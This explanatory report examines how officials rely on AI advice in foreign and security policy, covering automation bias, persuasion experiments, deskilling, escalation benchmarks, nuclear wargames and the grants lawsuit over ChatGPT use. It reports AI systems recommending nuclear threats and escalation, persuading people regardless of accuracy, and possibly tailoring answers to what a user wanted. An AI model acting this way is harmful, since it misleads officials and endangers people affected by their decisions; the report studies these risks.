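Her example works because a catapult launch is nearly the same task every time and a failure is obvious within seconds, so the navy can learn when to trust the computer. A foreign ministry that asks an AI how a rival will respond to sanctions has few comparable cases, and it may wait months to find out whether the answer was right.

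### Accepting what one already believes

Officials may also trust a system's advice when it matches their own views and dismiss it when it does not, which researchers call selective adherence. Experiments in the Netherlands tested this by giving participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

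The participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias. But whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faced negative stereotypes. This pattern did not appear in a repeat of the test with Dutch civil servants. They took part shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made them more cautious.

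The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* similarly seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. In foreign policy, first assessments often come from long-held views about a country or its leader. Suppose a minister believes that a neighbouring government is bluffing. She accepts an AI assessment that supports her view, but dismisses a later one that warns of an attack, on the grounds that AI systems make things up.

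Selective acceptance is hard to detect because it resembles independent judgment. If a ministry's records showed that the minister overruled the system in 40 per cent of cases, an inspector would still need to know what she thought before she read the advice. Chatbots make selective acceptance easier because a user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question until she gets one she prefers, whereas a desk officer would notice if she did this with him.

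### Persuasive advice and accurate advice

Even a reviewer who reads carefully may mistake a convincing answer for a correct one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

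The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A coaching tool that let the debaters practise against the AI did not close the gap.

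The AI systems seem to have outperformed the debaters by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with its persuasive effect, and the limits reduced the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

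Accuracy mattered much less, with accurate and inaccurate claims about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could barely tell when a partner was telling them falsehoods. Knowing more about the issue helped only a little. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

These were paid survey participants discussing political opinions with systems instructed to persuade them. A government's analytical tool would normally have no such instruction, and a specialist knows far more about her subject than a well-informed member of the public. The AI's influence also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, although it was still larger than that of the human persuaders. This later decline is little help to a minister who has to decide immediately.

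The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show that feeling convinced is poor evidence that advice is correct, and that a long answer full of facts may convince people mainly because it is long. If an official asks whether a naval exercise will provoke a rival and receives thirty claims in a few seconds, she cannot check them all, and the ones she doesn't check may still influence her. Shorter answers would give her a better chance of checking each claim, but the experiments tested persuasion and did not test whether brevity helps people find errors.

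### Losing the ability to disagree

A reviewer needs to be able to do the work herself to challenge the AI's answer, and deskilling weakens that ability. An analyst who no longer reads raw reports gradually forgets which sources exaggerate. She may not notice the loss, because her output is as good as ever while the system is working.

The best field evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some examinations still took place without AI, so researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction. Within months, the share of unaided examinations in which these experienced doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent.

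The comparison was observational, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall. The result may also apply less well to government. Spotting an adenoma is a visual skill that a doctor uses many times a week, while a political analyst relies more on accumulated knowledge, which may fade more slowly. However, a hospital can detect such a decline by counting the adenomas its doctors find. Few ministries keep comparable records for their analysts, so a similar decline could continue for years before a crisis exposed it.

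Evidence from office work is weaker. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, an essay on American diplomacy, cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. The survey cannot show whether confidence in AI reduces critical thinking, since people who think less critically may be more willing to trust AI.

The essay also quotes Miles Williams, who writes about AI and international affairs, as observing that the people who now use AI well learned their trade before it was available, and can check its work because they know how to do that work themselves. If he is right, the first generation of officials to use AI will make it look safer than it is. Their successors may never write the clumsy first assessments from which analysts learn, and so may never acquire the skills to check AI's work. Ministries can take steps to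 preserve these skills, but they have to start while they still employ people who have them.

### When the whole meeting agrees with the machine

Group pressure can silence even an expert who has kept her skills and spotted the AI's error. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that such pressure could sideline the most experienced people in a crisis meeting. They suggest that an intelligence analyst might hesitate to challenge a system that her colleagues consider all-knowing. They doubt that a human in the loop would be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show".

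Deferring to an AI system can make a group less accurate even if the system is more accurate than every person in it. Suppose five advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. Their majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, because the others can outvote one or two who are wrong. If all five instead follow a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, each adviser becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls from 84 per cent to 75 because it now has only one opinion.

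Advisers are never fully independent. They read the same cables and often went to the same universities, and most of the American intelligence agencies made the same mistake about Iraq's aluminium tubes. The more alike advisers already are, the less independence they lose by sharing an AI system. Chivvis and Kavanagh also think AI could help a group think more widely by countering its tendency to fixate on the first option it hears or the latest news. Much may depend on whether the group asks the AI for the best option, which invites everyone to agree, or for the strongest objections, which would help doubters make their case.

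Chivvis and Kavanagh did not measure whether officials defer to AI, and they saw no deference in their workshop. They expect much to depend on a group's experience with AI before the crisis begins. Testing for deference would require several groups of officials to work through the same crisis, some with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong and some without one.

### Do people and AI do better together?

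People and AI often fail to correct each other's mistakes, though the case for giving officials AI advice assumes that they will. fp21 summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of many experiments, which found that, on average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two would have done alone, but better than the average person without AI. The pairs did poorly at making decisions and well at creating content.

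How people divide the work with AI probably explains much of this difference. In a decision task, the person and the AI usually answer the same question, and the person then has to choose between the two answers. To choose well, she needs to know when the AI is more reliable than she is, and over-trust and aversion both distort that judgment. In a writing task, she can see on the page which paragraphs are good, keep those and replace the rest. A government briefing involves both kinds of task, so an adviser who uses a chatbot may produce a briefing that is better written but reaches a worse judgment, and readers will notice the quality of the writing first.

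Medical trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a trial in which access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed strongly by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outscore the model working alone. On average, doctors with a language model outperform doctors without one on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varies widely.

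A 2026 trial in the same review tested having the AI give the first opinion and having it give the second. Doctors did better with either approach than with conventional resources. Having advisers write down their own view first is still a sensible precaution, but this trial suggests that seeing an AI answer first does not necessarily ruin a professional's judgment. Unlike the test cases in such trials, most policy questions have no known answers, so a government cannot easily find out whether its officials are improving the AI's advice or making it worse.

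fp21 describes a 2025 trial in which experienced software developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved since then, but the developers' mistake about their own work is a reason to distrust surveys in which officials say that AI helps them.

Better design can help reviewers, but explanations alone may not. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In another study it covers, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation from the same system does not give the reviewer an independent way to check the system's advice.

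Reviewers seem to judge AI output better when they can verify the evidence behind it. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares a model that only reasoned in text with an agentic system that also used tools whose results physicians could verify. With the text-only model, physicians trusted incorrect outputs at a rate of 27.4 per cent and distrusted correct ones at a rate of 52.9 per cent. The agentic system significantly reduced these errors overall. In 49 of the 50 cases where physicians found circular logic or invented facts in its reasoning, they also marked down its conclusion. An intelligence analyst could check an AI's reasoning in the same way if the system linked each claim to the original report and she had the time and clearance to open it.

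## How good is AI advice on foreign and security policy?

The harm officials do by deferring to AI depends on how often its advice is wrong. AI systems are good at finding and reading documents, and in 2026 they caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that have a clear answer by a fixed date. But nobody has shown that they give good advice on what a government should do in a crisis. When researchers ask language models such questions, the answers depend on the model and the country it is advising, and the same model often answers differently when asked again.

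### The case for asking a machine

In 2013, news outlets in Iraq and Syria reported that foreign fighters were entering Iraq. The international press hardly covered this, and Washington mostly assumed that Iraq was becoming more stable. In *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*, Siddiqui recalls that her team in Baghdad passed warnings to the National Security Council. She thinks a system that could translate and combine local reporting could have produced a clearer warning sooner. A language model can read every local paper overnight, which is more than an embassy's limited number of Arabic readers can do.

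The next year the Islamic State group seized the Mosul Dam, whose collapse could have killed a huge number of people downstream. The US Army had no hydrologist in the country. Siddiqui, the embassy's science officer, briefed the senior American commander every day, using physics she had not touched for years. In an emergency, the alternative to AI may be a diplomat interpreting a dam's pressure readings as best she can, rather than the good specialist people usually compare AI with.

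AI is also fast and cheap. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a person's week of research in half an hour. To answer one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board. The older way to get a first-rate forecast was to hire a team of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says this takes several weeks and costs thousands of dollars.

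Supporters of AI advice also expect it to be consistent, because software does not get tired or hold a grudge against another department. The tests of nuclear advice described below cast doubt on this for language models.

### Forecasts with a date and an answer

Forecasting is the part of an adviser's work that outsiders can score most easily, because they can compare the probability a forecaster gave with what happened. A common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who said 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and the lowest average over many questions is best.

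Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and AI systems, reported in February that people were still ahead. It projected that AI could overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its selected professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had matched superforecasters on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

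Superforecasters are a high standard. According to Hindustan Times, a 2015 study led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers found that they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. A government's own experts are not necessarily superforecasters, and few ministries score their experts' predictions, so a ministry may not know whether the AI is better than its staff.

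The results are less conclusive than the headlines suggest. Parity here means that the institute found no statistically significant difference between the AI systems and skilled people, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Even the forecaster at Preseen, who has good reason to promote AI, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. Stories about betting profits are weaker evidence still, because many people now bet with the help of AI and newspapers write about the ones who get rich. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on events, yet the company's system did not finish in the top five of the September cup.

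The winning systems also differ from the general-purpose chatbots a minister might use. Their makers combine several language models, have them debate a question, and in some cases give them paywalled data. Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind these systems. Governments can buy the specialised systems, and The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of the companies, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

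Tournament questions leave out much of what a minister needs to know. They must be about something anyone can check by a fixed date, such as whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by the end of the year. Few of them cover what would change if the minister acted. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") than on ordinary ones. The experts consulted for the article still thought AI was weaker than the best people at conditional questions, but they had not yet measured the gap.

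Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose governments mostly send aircraft carriers to places where war already looks likely, and each carrier makes war less likely. An AI system could still forecast, accurately, that war is more likely in the cases where a carrier sails. A minister who read the forecast as advice would keep the ship in port. To advise her well, the system would have to separate the carrier's effect on the risk of war from the reasons for sending it.

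### What a model recommends

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, worked with the company Scale AI to test which actions language models recommend to governments. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 short scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers wrote and reviewed the scenarios, and at least two people other than the writer checked each one for wording that might push a model towards one answer.

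The scenarios have blanks in place of country names. In one, state A has declared a border treaty with state B void, while B regards the matter as settled. A needs the disputed land's natural resources and can either accept B's position or rush troops in to occupy the area. The researchers filled the blanks with pairs such as Russia and China or the United States and Mexico, turning 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions.

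The researchers counted an answer as escalatory if it involved force, meaning an attack, a blockade, a clash or a declaration of war. For about half of the escalation scenarios, they also ran a version with a middle option, such as a threat, a show of force or a cyber operation.

The study tested seven models from 2024 and ran the commercial ones on 13 December of that year. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force most often, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the most restrained. Llama 3.1 8B chose force at a 26 per cent higher rate than the larger version of the same model. A ministry that moved to a smaller version to save money might therefore get more aggressive advice without knowing it.

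The options offered mattered too. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was restraint, but it mostly chose to make a threat when that was also an option. An aide who asks a chatbot "should we strike or not?" may get a more warlike answer than an aide who asks what the government could do.

Recommendations also depended on the country. In the two-option questions, three models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, and no model did so for China, India or Russia. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the pattern to the models' training text. Some difference may be justified, since states have different armed forces and allies. But the pattern largely held when the researchers compared only scenarios that all five countries shared, so an American and a Russian official who described the same dispute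 to the same chatbot could get different advice.

The models differed much less on subjects other than escalation, which was the only one where the differences between them were statistically significant. All seven recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75 per cent of the time. CSIS thinks they probably did so because their training text often discusses international institutions led by Western countries.

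### The 2026 edition

The models of 2024 are now out of date. Jensen and colleagues planned to repeat the test on newer models, but the successor, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), is a new test that covers only nuclear policy. The team put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

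In the 76 escalation scenarios, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Almost all of the nuclear recommendations were threats, and each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

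This time the United States received the mildest advice. Averaged over all models, the nuclear share was about 10 per cent when the model advised the United States and 31 per cent when it advised North Korea. The two tests used different models, scenarios and options, so they cannot show whether the earlier pattern has reversed. Some of the variation may reflect the models' accurate knowledge of the countries. Pakistan, which had the second-highest share, after North Korea, does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

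The most worrying result is that the models often answered the same question inconsistently. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, another Chinese model, that figure was 42 per cent. An official who asks once gets one confident answer and cannot tell that asking again might have produced a contradictory one.

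The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A stricter setting would probably make the answers more repeatable, but no more correct. Gemini was by far the most consistent model in a crisis. It recommended not escalating more often than any other model did, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The multiple-choice format misses some of the advice a model would give in free text. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation, as a diplomat might well have done. Human experts did not answer the questions in either benchmark, so the results can't show whether a minister would get steadier or wiser advice from her own staff.

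### Crisis games

Benchmark questions don't test how a model handles the other side's response in a crisis, so researchers have had language models play through whole crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly. Some began arms races, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. Only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate, even in scenarios that began without a conflict.

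Rivera and colleagues noted that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than the models, but they took that comparison from other studies. They suggested that the models may have picked up a bias from the academic literature, which covers how states escalate much more than how they stop, but left that idea for others to test.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models directly with national security experts by giving both the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Later papers disagree about how aggressive the models were. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes them as significantly more aggressive than the human players. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the original study's milder wording, that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and shift with the scenario.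 The milder wording is safer to rely on, but the study tested models that developers have since replaced.

Payne, of King's College London, ran the best-known recent study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led one of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

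At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which is aimed at the enemy's homeland. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent back off only 25 per cent of the time.

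All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme level of escalation, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against a different model. With one, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. Still, a ministry that tested such a model only on slow-moving crises could have concluded that it was safe.

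Payne's study had no human players. He compares the models' behavior with history, in which no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and admits that this record may owe something to luck. The models were also competing to win, and their instructions described some of the leaders they played as unpredictable or tolerant of risk. Playing such a leader in a contest is a different task from advising a cautious one.

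GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the nuclear benchmark, and the results differed greatly. Part of the gap arises because each game involved many choices, about 31 on average counting both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate consistent with the benchmark results, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear use, but Payne found 95 per cent. The rest of the difference must come from the set-up, including an opponent who retaliates and a score to win. Neither the benchmark nor the games show the model's "true" willingness to recommend nuclear use, because its behaviour depends heavily on the situation and the instructions.

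According to the nuclear benchmark's review of earlier work, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models play a dispute over Greenland and compares their moves with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Past decisions are an easy human baseline to use, but governments have not always acted wisely.

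### Why nobody can mark the answers

Advice to a government cannot be verified the way a mathematical proof can, by checking each line without regard to who wrote it or how. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks have no correct answers, so they measure what models tend to recommend, not whether the recommendations are good.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system or a human expert forecasts better, partly because comparable events are rare. Suppose the real chance that a rival will back down is 80 per cent, and an AI system says 80 while a desk officer says 60. Forecasts can be scored by their squared error, with lower scores being better. If the rival backs down, the AI scores 0.04 and the officer 0.16. But one time in five the rival stands firm, and the AI scores worse, with 0.64 to the officer's 0.36. Such bad luck evens out over several hundred questions, but a foreign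 minister may face only two or three serious confrontations in her career.

Evaluators also can't observe what would have happened if the government had chosen the option it rejected. If a minister cancels a naval exercise because an AI system warned that it would provoke a rival, and the rival stays quiet, the warning may have prevented a clash or may have been wrong. Good warnings are the hardest to confirm, since acting on one may prevent the event that would have proved it right.

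Secrecy makes the problem worse. The purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes became clear only after an invasion let inspectors search the country. Evidence of whether a foreign leader intended to attack may come out decades later, if at all, and by then nobody is using the model that gave the advice. Outside researchers also have to write their tests from public material, so they cannot see how a system performs with the classified reports a government would give it.

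Finally, people disagree about what the advice should achieve. Two officials can accept the same estimate, that a threat has a 70 per cent chance of making a rival withdraw and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, and still disagree about whether to make it because one cares more about the ally under pressure and the other about the soldiers who would fight. A model that always recommends restraint will look safe in a test of escalation but could be a poor adviser to a country whose security depends on credible threats.

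Human experts' answers could at least be compared with the models'. The nuclear study did not collect them because experts can disagree starkly, so a fair sample would have to be large. Collecting one would be worth the expense. If experts disagreed as often as the models do, the inconsistency would seem to reflect the difficulty of the questions more than a defect in the software, although a minister can ask an expert why she changed her mind.

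### Reading, forecasting and judging

The evidence favours AI most clearly for searching, translating and summarising large amounts of text. Much of the direct evidence from foreign ministries is testimony like Siddiqui's, but the forecasting results support it, because a system could hardly win the Metaculus Cup without finding the right documents and reading them correctly. Errors in this work are also relatively easy to catch if someone keeps the originals and has time to check the AI's output against them.

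A ministry can cheaply test an AI system on short-range forecasts with public outcomes by recording the system's probabilities alongside those of its own staff and scoring both after six months. The result would apply only to the kinds of questions the ministry asked.

Skill at designing policy is harder to assess, and the most direct comparison with human advisers comes from Chinese domestic policy. In *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025) removed the recommendations from ten academic papers on social security and asked GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write new ones based on the rest. Experts then compared the new recommendations with the originals.

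The models were good at laying out a systematic policy but poor at balancing the interests of the groups involved and controlling the cost to the state, which are the parts of a proposal that politicians argue about. DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on every measure, perhaps because its developers had trained it on more Chinese material. Ten papers are a small sample, and the models had an advantage because human researchers had already collected the facts and decided which ones mattered.

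There is almost no evidence that AI gives good advice in an unprecedented crisis. AI forecasters do well partly because they look up how often similar things have happened before, but no such record exists for a nuclear exchange between great powers. The forecaster at Preseen is impressed by the machines but still thinks their judgment is generally worse than people's, because they lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living. Human leaders have no experience of such a crisis either, but they and their advisers fear it, as do the leaders on the other side, and Payne suggests that this shared fear helped to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

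AI also cannot use information that nobody has written down. Before the Brexit referendum of 2016, Siddiqui met hundreds of people across Britain and heard a frustration with migration from the European Union that the London press rarely reported. Her team used those conversations to warn the State Department to prepare for the consequences. As a diplomat, she has an interest in arguing for the value of diplomats, and hindsight may have shaped her account. But her point still holds for what a foreign minister says over dinner or leaves out of a speech. A language model can compare a dinner remark with every earlier report on the same minister, but only after a diplomat has heard and reported it.

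## Who answers for a decision based on AI analysis?

An official who acts on an AI system's analysis is still responsible for the decision. In May 2026, an American court rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT. But holding an official to account also requires a record of what happened and a body with the power to ask about it. In foreign and security policy, one or both are often missing.

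### What changes when the analyst is a model

Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that knows who made the decision. It also needs that person's reasons, a record to check them against, and the power to ask questions and attach consequences to the answers. Investigators of the Iraq failure had most of these things.

If a minister approves a naval exercise on a chatbot's advice, those who hold her to account can still question her about the decision. But no person made the underlying judgment that the rival would not feel provoked. The minister can say she had no reason to doubt that judgment, and there is no specialist to explain why it seemed right.

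The reasons behind an AI analysis are also harder to recover than those behind a human one. An inquiry can ask a human analyst what she knew on the day and compare her answer with her notes and her colleagues' memories. If it asks a model the same question a year later, the model generates a new answer, which may contradict the original. The developer may have withdrawn the version that produced the analysis by then.

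However, using AI can improve the record of the advice behind a decision, provided someone keeps the conversation. Advice spoken to a president in a corridor leaves no record, whereas a chatbot conversation is already in writing. It also includes the official's question, which can reveal more than the answer because it shows what the official wanted to know.

A parliamentary committee cannot summon an AI model, but it can call the official who used it or the company that made it. The official may not know why the model answered as it did, and the company may not know what the official asked. Unlike a model, a human analyst also risks career damage from a committee's questions. Much of the effect of that risk comes before any hearing, because an analyst who expects questions about a doubtful source has a reason to check it first.

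Advisers can also hold their superiors to account. The Energy Department's dissent about the tubes stayed in the classified text, where investigators later found it. An adviser who resigns in protest alerts people outside the government. A model may refuse a request, but usually only the user sees the refusal, and she can rephrase it or open a different chatbot.

### The humanities grants

The most complete public account of officials acting on a language model's output comes from a lawsuit over humanities grants, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Federal judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reconstructs what happened from internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

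The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that pays for research, museums and archives. Panels of outside experts normally assess each application, and the agency's staff make a recommendation. A council that includes 26 private citizens then advises the chair, who decides. Early in 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding work related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the staff rated existing grants by how closely they were connected to DEI.

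In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting unit, took over the agency's review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed a humanities project. Fox went back to grants that the staff had marked as unrelated to DEI. Neither man read the applications. Instead, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know what definition ChatGPT was using.

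Asking whether something relates "at all" to a broad theme encourages a yes. ChatGPT found DEI in a whaling museum's plan for an inclusive exhibition, in old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and in a history of how the plastics industry influenced city governments. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and produced reasons to suit, but nobody tested this.

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings and gave the lists to the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that a chatbot had written the explanations. McDonald objected by email that some of the grants showed no connection with DEI and should continue, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox had told McDonald that they were under pressure from the top, and Cavanaugh later admitted that this was a tactic to hurry him. DOGE then wrote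 the termination letters, sent them from outside the agency's email system and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

More than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, ended this way. About 40 grants from the Biden years survived. One version of the letter cited the president's agenda and the agency's new priorities but did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

When the grantees and scholarly societies sued, the government produced 27 documents as its record of the decision. None showed who had chosen which grants to terminate, or how. McMahon ordered a proper search, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents, some of which revealed the use of ChatGPT. In 2025, before she had this evidence, she held that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE acted without legal authority. In 2026, the new evidence led her to rule for them on that point. She also ruled that the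 terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection.

### "It was ChatGPT"

The government's lawyers suggested that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, and that Fox had used its answers only as an intermediate step. McMahon treated the classifications as the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers without any meaningful review. The government could not name one grant that survived because Fox had read ChatGPT's explanation and disagreed.

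Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, points out that the conversations with ChatGPT helped the plaintiffs by recording the government's criterion in its own words. Courts rarely get such plain evidence of a discriminatory motive. If two officials had sorted the grants by talking in person, they might have left no evidence.

Ascher takes the case to mean that language models are tools and agencies should use them only where accountable officials can properly review the output. That is good advice, but the ruling is narrower. The terminations would have been unconstitutional even if ChatGPT had classified every grant perfectly, because the criterion was at fault. McMahon did not decide whether officials act unlawfully when they rely on AI analysis they have not checked, the question most cases of bad AI advice would raise. Ascher also attributes all the terminations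 to ChatGPT's output, whereas McMahon counts 1,057 grants that ended solely because the review had linked them to DEI.

The ruling had modest consequences. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so the order binds the government and imposes no personal penalty on either man. The ruling may not be final, since a federal appeals court is now considering whether the terminations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case summary from the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group.

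### Who deserves the blame?

Some philosophers argue that AI creates a responsibility gap, in which a serious mistake could be nobody's fault. An official cannot foresee a particular error in a system she did not build, the developer cannot foresee every use of it, and the model cannot deserve blame.

The grants case has no such gap, because Fox could have read the explanations and seen that many were absurd. A better test is a case where everyone behaves well. Suppose a foreign ministry tests a translation system for a year before using it. The system later mistranslates an ambiguous threat. An experienced analyst compares the translation with the original but misreads the threat too, and the minister acts on the translation. It is hard to say that anyone deserves blame.

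A person can have a duty to explain an error and correct it even if the error was not their fault. Ministers in many countries answer to parliament for mistakes by officials they have never met. Before deploying an AI system, a government could likewise name the person who will answer for the system's errors. Someone would then be accountable for every error, though it would be unfair to punish that person for one they could not have prevented.

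Often, several people or organizations could be to blame. After the strike on the school in Minab, officials disagreed over whether to blame reliance on Maven or staff who had ignored warnings, and Palantir said it was not responsible for the data. Each of these accounts could be partly true, and an inquiry that accepts only one will overlook others who share responsibility.

The blame often goes to whoever was nearest when things went wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her analogy a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The analyst who sent out the false report about the Chinese ship is an obvious candidate. The analyst did make serious mistakes, but an inquiry that looked only at those would not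 establish who had allowed chatbots into intelligence reports without a reliable check, or why the commanders had aircraft in the air before anyone rechecked the evidence.

In the grants case, the letters carried the name of McDonald, the head of the agency. Without a lawsuit, the grantees would have had good reason to blame him, though he had tried to save some of their projects. He later testified that he had made the final decision, but McMahon did not believe him. The person who signs a decision can therefore be the wrong one to hold responsible, whatever their rank and even if they accept responsibility.

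Officials may also deliberately use a system to make their own choice look like the result of a neutral process, which some philosophers call agency laundering. The grants case partly fits this description. A spreadsheet with a separate explanation for each grant made it look as though someone had considered them one by one. But DOGE did not at first present ChatGPT as an impartial judge, and McDonald did not know it had been used. The government used ChatGPT to deflect blame only later, in court.

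A simpler view, opposed to all three arguments, is that whoever chose the tool and relied on it is responsible. This gives officials a reason to check what they use, and a court can apply it without proof that anyone meant to use the machine to avoid blame. It worked well in the grants case because Fox both chose ChatGPT and relied on it. In an intelligence agency, different people usually do these things. A procurement office buys the system, a commander sets the deadline, and an analyst has ten minutes to decide whether to trust the answer. McMahon's reasoning makes the government answerable for the result but provides no way to divide responsibility among those three.

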